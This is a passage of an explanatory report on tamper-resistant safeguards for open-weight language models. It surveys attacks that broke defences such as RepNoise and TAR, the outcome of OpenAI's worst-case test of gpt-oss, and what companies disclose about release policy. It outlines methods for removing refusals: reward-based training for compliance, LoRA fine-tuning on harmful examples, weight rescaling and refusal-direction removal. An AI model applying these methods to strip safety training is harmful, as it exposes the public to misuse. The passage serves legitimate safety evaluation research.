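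TamperBench, a toolkit by Hossain and colleagues, doesn't require public weights. It accepts either a Hugging Face model name or a path to local files, so developers can test a defence and keep it private. In their review, Casper and colleagues call for openness about research, methods and evaluations as well as weights, but this is only a recommendation.

### The precedent of image classifiers

Researchers who defend image classifiers against altered pictures had a custom of re-testing one another's work years before RMU or TAR. After the 2018 study that broke most of the defences it examined, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen more in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They chose defences that illustrated different ideas, all accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences, and reported on every one they chose. All thirteen did substantially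 worse than their developers had claimed, even though the attacks stayed within the developers' threat models.

By then, developers were testing their defences much more seriously. Athalye and colleagues had argued that every proposal for a defence should include an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with full knowledge of the finished defence. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defence papers with such an attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But developers often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The attacks that succeeded were simpler than those in the papers and used only known techniques.

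This suggests that developers' own tests can't replace tests by outsiders, even when developers use the right kind of attack. It also counts against relying on an automated benchmark. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences, and concluded that people have to adapt attacks to each one. Tampering attacks seem to need the same adaptation. For example, a wide search over fine-tuning settings would not have included the weight rescaling that Rosati, Carbo and colleagues used against filtered models.

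The developers of all thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked had published their code or supplied it on request. Before submitting their paper, Tramèr and colleagues wrote to each team and offered to share their attack code or altered pictures. All but one replied, and every team that replied accepted that the attacks worked. Tramèr and colleagues then published their attack code so that others could check it.

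Code alone is less useful for language models, because retraining a defence such as TAR takes far more computing power than retraining a small image classifier.

### Attacks before publication

Some faults in the published defences would have taken little effort to find earlier, such as RepNoise's sensitivity to the order of the attack data and the effect of one extra token on TAR's first checkpoint. An outside group with a week and a draft checkpoint might well have found both.

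Developers can have a defence tested early without releasing the model publicly. RepNoise's developers gave a model directly to Deeb and Roger, and another team could do the same with an unpublished defence. But the developers would then choose the testers, and might also decide how much time the testers had and whether anyone else saw the results. A public checkpoint also reaches people the developers wouldn't have thought to ask.

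Developers can also recruit people who have broken other defences, though this evidently doesn't guarantee that a team will think of every attack on its own defence. Stephen Casper worked on the 2025 study in which tampering defeated many defences, and then on the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues released. That team did not try the rescaling that later made the filtered models easier to retrain.

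This overlap also makes some outside tests less independent than they look. Casper helped develop latent adversarial training, one of the defences tested in Hossain and colleagues' study, and was also on the study team. The defence did badly, so there is little reason to suspect favouritism here, but a favourable result from the same people would need more checking.

### What companies ship

Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports for ten widely downloaded language-model families released in 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3, and for six image and video generators. None of the sixteen reports mentions tamper-resistant training. Only OpenAI reported tests in which it had tampered with its model, gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues caution that companies may use safeguards without describing them.

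In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, reached a similar conclusion. It listed open releases by seven companies (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba) and recorded no tamper-resistant safeguards for any of them. Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai had released the weights of their most advanced models, while the other four had released only those of less advanced ones. Both surveys date from 2025, so they don't cover models released since.

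Six of the ten language-model developers reported some safety-related selection of training data, which is relevant because filtering has resisted tampering better than most defences that developers add afterwards. But the descriptions for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 were each at most three sentences long, and some of the longer descriptions covered later safety training rather than the pretraining data, where filtering is likely to matter most.

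Ordinary safety training gives little protection at larger sizes either. Hossain and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct on 64 harmful examples, with 30 trials per model. Harmfulness scores reached 0.86 and 0.93 out of 1, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the eight-billion-parameter versions. Casper and colleagues report that people have published thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

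Casper and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the companies' silence: the companies don't use tamper-resistant methods, they use them without saying so, or effective methods don't yet exist. They add that private companies have little incentive to develop such safeguards. TAR's record makes the third reason plausible. A company that used TAR would have to release a model that was much worse at arithmetic and writing, and an attacker could still remove the protection with a modest amount of fine-tuning.

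### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI took a different approach with gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed that attackers would get past the safeguards, and fine-tuned the larger model to see how dangerous it could become. They assumed a skilled attacker who could collect specialist data and spend at least a million dollars on computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. This attacker is far better funded than those in most tests of defences.

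Wallace and colleagues easily removed the model's refusals using reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some answers over others. They rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, and refusals fell to nearly zero. Its general ability held up on tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and another to be as capable as possible in cybersecurity. They compared both with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level in these areas. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

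The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four internal tests and did worse on the other three. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average. It also scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model, when both could browse the web.

Training on 264 cybersecurity challenges raised scores on professional-level challenges only slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance, and the scores stayed below o3's. Without hints, none of the models completed any of the five simulated network attacks. Removing refusals couldn't help because the original model had never refused these tasks. Browsing helped the model make progress only 4% of the time. Wallace and colleagues estimate that solving 75% of the professional-level challenges would take 367 attempts at each one.

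OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned models had not reached the High level, and the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. The group's conclusion depends on how well Wallace and colleagues could imitate a determined attacker. They acknowledge that they had fairly little specialist data, used simple software around the model, and did not try further pretraining on hazardous documents. Each of these limits could have led them to underestimate the risk.

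The comparison with other open-weight models has a different bias. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those models for harm, so an attacker could probably get higher scores from them. Gpt-oss may therefore add even less to what was already available than the comparison suggests. Small additions can still accumulate. If each new open-weight model scored three points above the best existing one, every release would look minor, but ten releases would add thirty points. Wallace and colleagues give a similar warning and say that developers should also consider the total risk.

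The experiment included a weak test of filtering. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous material from the pretraining data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets, but it had not halved them for its closed model o4-mini. After similar training to remove refusals, the two models did about equally well on biology. This suggests that halving the data achieved little, but it is weaker evidence about the filtering by O'Brien and colleagues, who tried to remove nearly all the hazardous text.

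OpenAI also asked outsiders to review the method before release. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI gave a draft of the paper and unpublished details to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and to SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. They could also question OpenAI's researchers for an hour. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked most urgent. OpenAI added training data on correcting laboratory procedures and built a new test from procedures that could not be found online.

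This is a useful example of outside review before release, although the reviewers were checking an estimate of risk rather than trying to break a defence. The approach works only while models are weak enough to release without safeguards. Wallace and colleagues think even small open-weight models may eventually reach the High level if progress continues. They say safe releases would then probably need new methods, and cite TAR and earlier work by Henderson and colleagues as examples of ways to stop users from fine-tuning a model for certain tasks.

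### Official guidance

Governments had not decided what developers should do before an open-weight release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found in *Beyond the Binary* that there was no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release advanced models openly. Without one, a company could publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary guidance on complying with the EU's AI Act. It advises developers of both open and closed models to adopt basic technical safety measures before release. Developers can't easily monitor an open-weight model after release, so for these models the code puts more emphasis on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to the people who will build on them.

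This advice is broad enough that a developer could follow it by training a model to refuse harmful requests, documenting the training carefully and warning users about the risks, and still release a model whose refusals disappear after a few minutes of fine-tuning. Whether such a model counts as adequately safeguarded depends on whether evaluators test it as released or after tampering.

According to Özcan and colleagues, the United States had no enforceable framework specifically for developing or releasing open-weight models as of July 2025, and Britain had no targeted framework either. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks that could apply to these models. China's rules covered both open and closed models but mainly dealt with matters such as content, intellectual property and users' rights.

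Özcan and colleagues propose that developers release advanced models only with credible evidence that they can reduce the risks effectively. A tamper-resistant defence that had survived serious outside attack could be part of that evidence. A developer's own report that a defence resisted thousands of fine-tuning steps should count for much less, because outside researchers broke RepNoise and TAR.

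### Is it worth publishing a defence that may break?

The main benefit of releasing a checkpoint is that everyone can attack the same model. If two groups disagree about a result, they can rerun each other's attacks without arguing over who trained the defence correctly. Release also helps when developers change a defence, because a changed defence needs a new adaptive attack, as Athalye and colleagues point out. Outsiders could attempt one on TAR because its developers released the corrected checkpoint too.

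Releasing a research checkpoint usually adds little direct danger. The RMU, RepNoise and TAR checkpoints were all made from models anyone could already download. Someone who breaks one of these defences generally ends up with a model no more capable than the original, and often less capable.

The larger harm is misplaced trust. Someone who wants a safer model for a school or a public chatbot may find a defended checkpoint and the paper reporting that its defence works, but miss a later paper showing how to break it. The developers can put a warning on the download page or take the files down, but they can't recall copies. They should probably label such checkpoints as research material from the start, because they can't know how long the defence will last.

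Publishing attacks is also risky, since a method that breaks one model may work on others. Wallace and colleagues described their fine-tuning only in outline and kept the resulting models private. That was reasonable for models they had trained to be harmful, but it means outsiders can't check the models' scores directly. Outsiders can still fine-tune the public version of gpt-oss and see whether their own models score higher.

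Release also puts a developer's reputation at risk. The failures of RepNoise and TAR are well documented partly because their developers published weights and code. A defence that nobody else can download may have no known breaks only because nobody has attacked it. If reviewers treat the lack of known breaks as a sign of strength, they reward developers for withholding their weights. Reviewers could instead give little credit to a claim of tamper resistance until outsiders have had a chance to test it.

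Releasing defended weights is riskier for a company with a powerful new model if no undefended version is public. Attackers who break the safeguards get a version they could not get before, and the company can't recall the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest releasing such models in stages, for example to a small group of testers first. A company could also let people fine-tune the model on its own servers, where it could still withdraw access if the safeguards failed.

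That arrangement would not cover every attack, because removing the refusal direction or rescaling the weights requires access to the model's internals. Some testers would need both the weights before the public release and permission to attack them. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers don't consistently offer legal protection for good-faith safety research, and that some impose legal terms or technical obstacles that hinder it.
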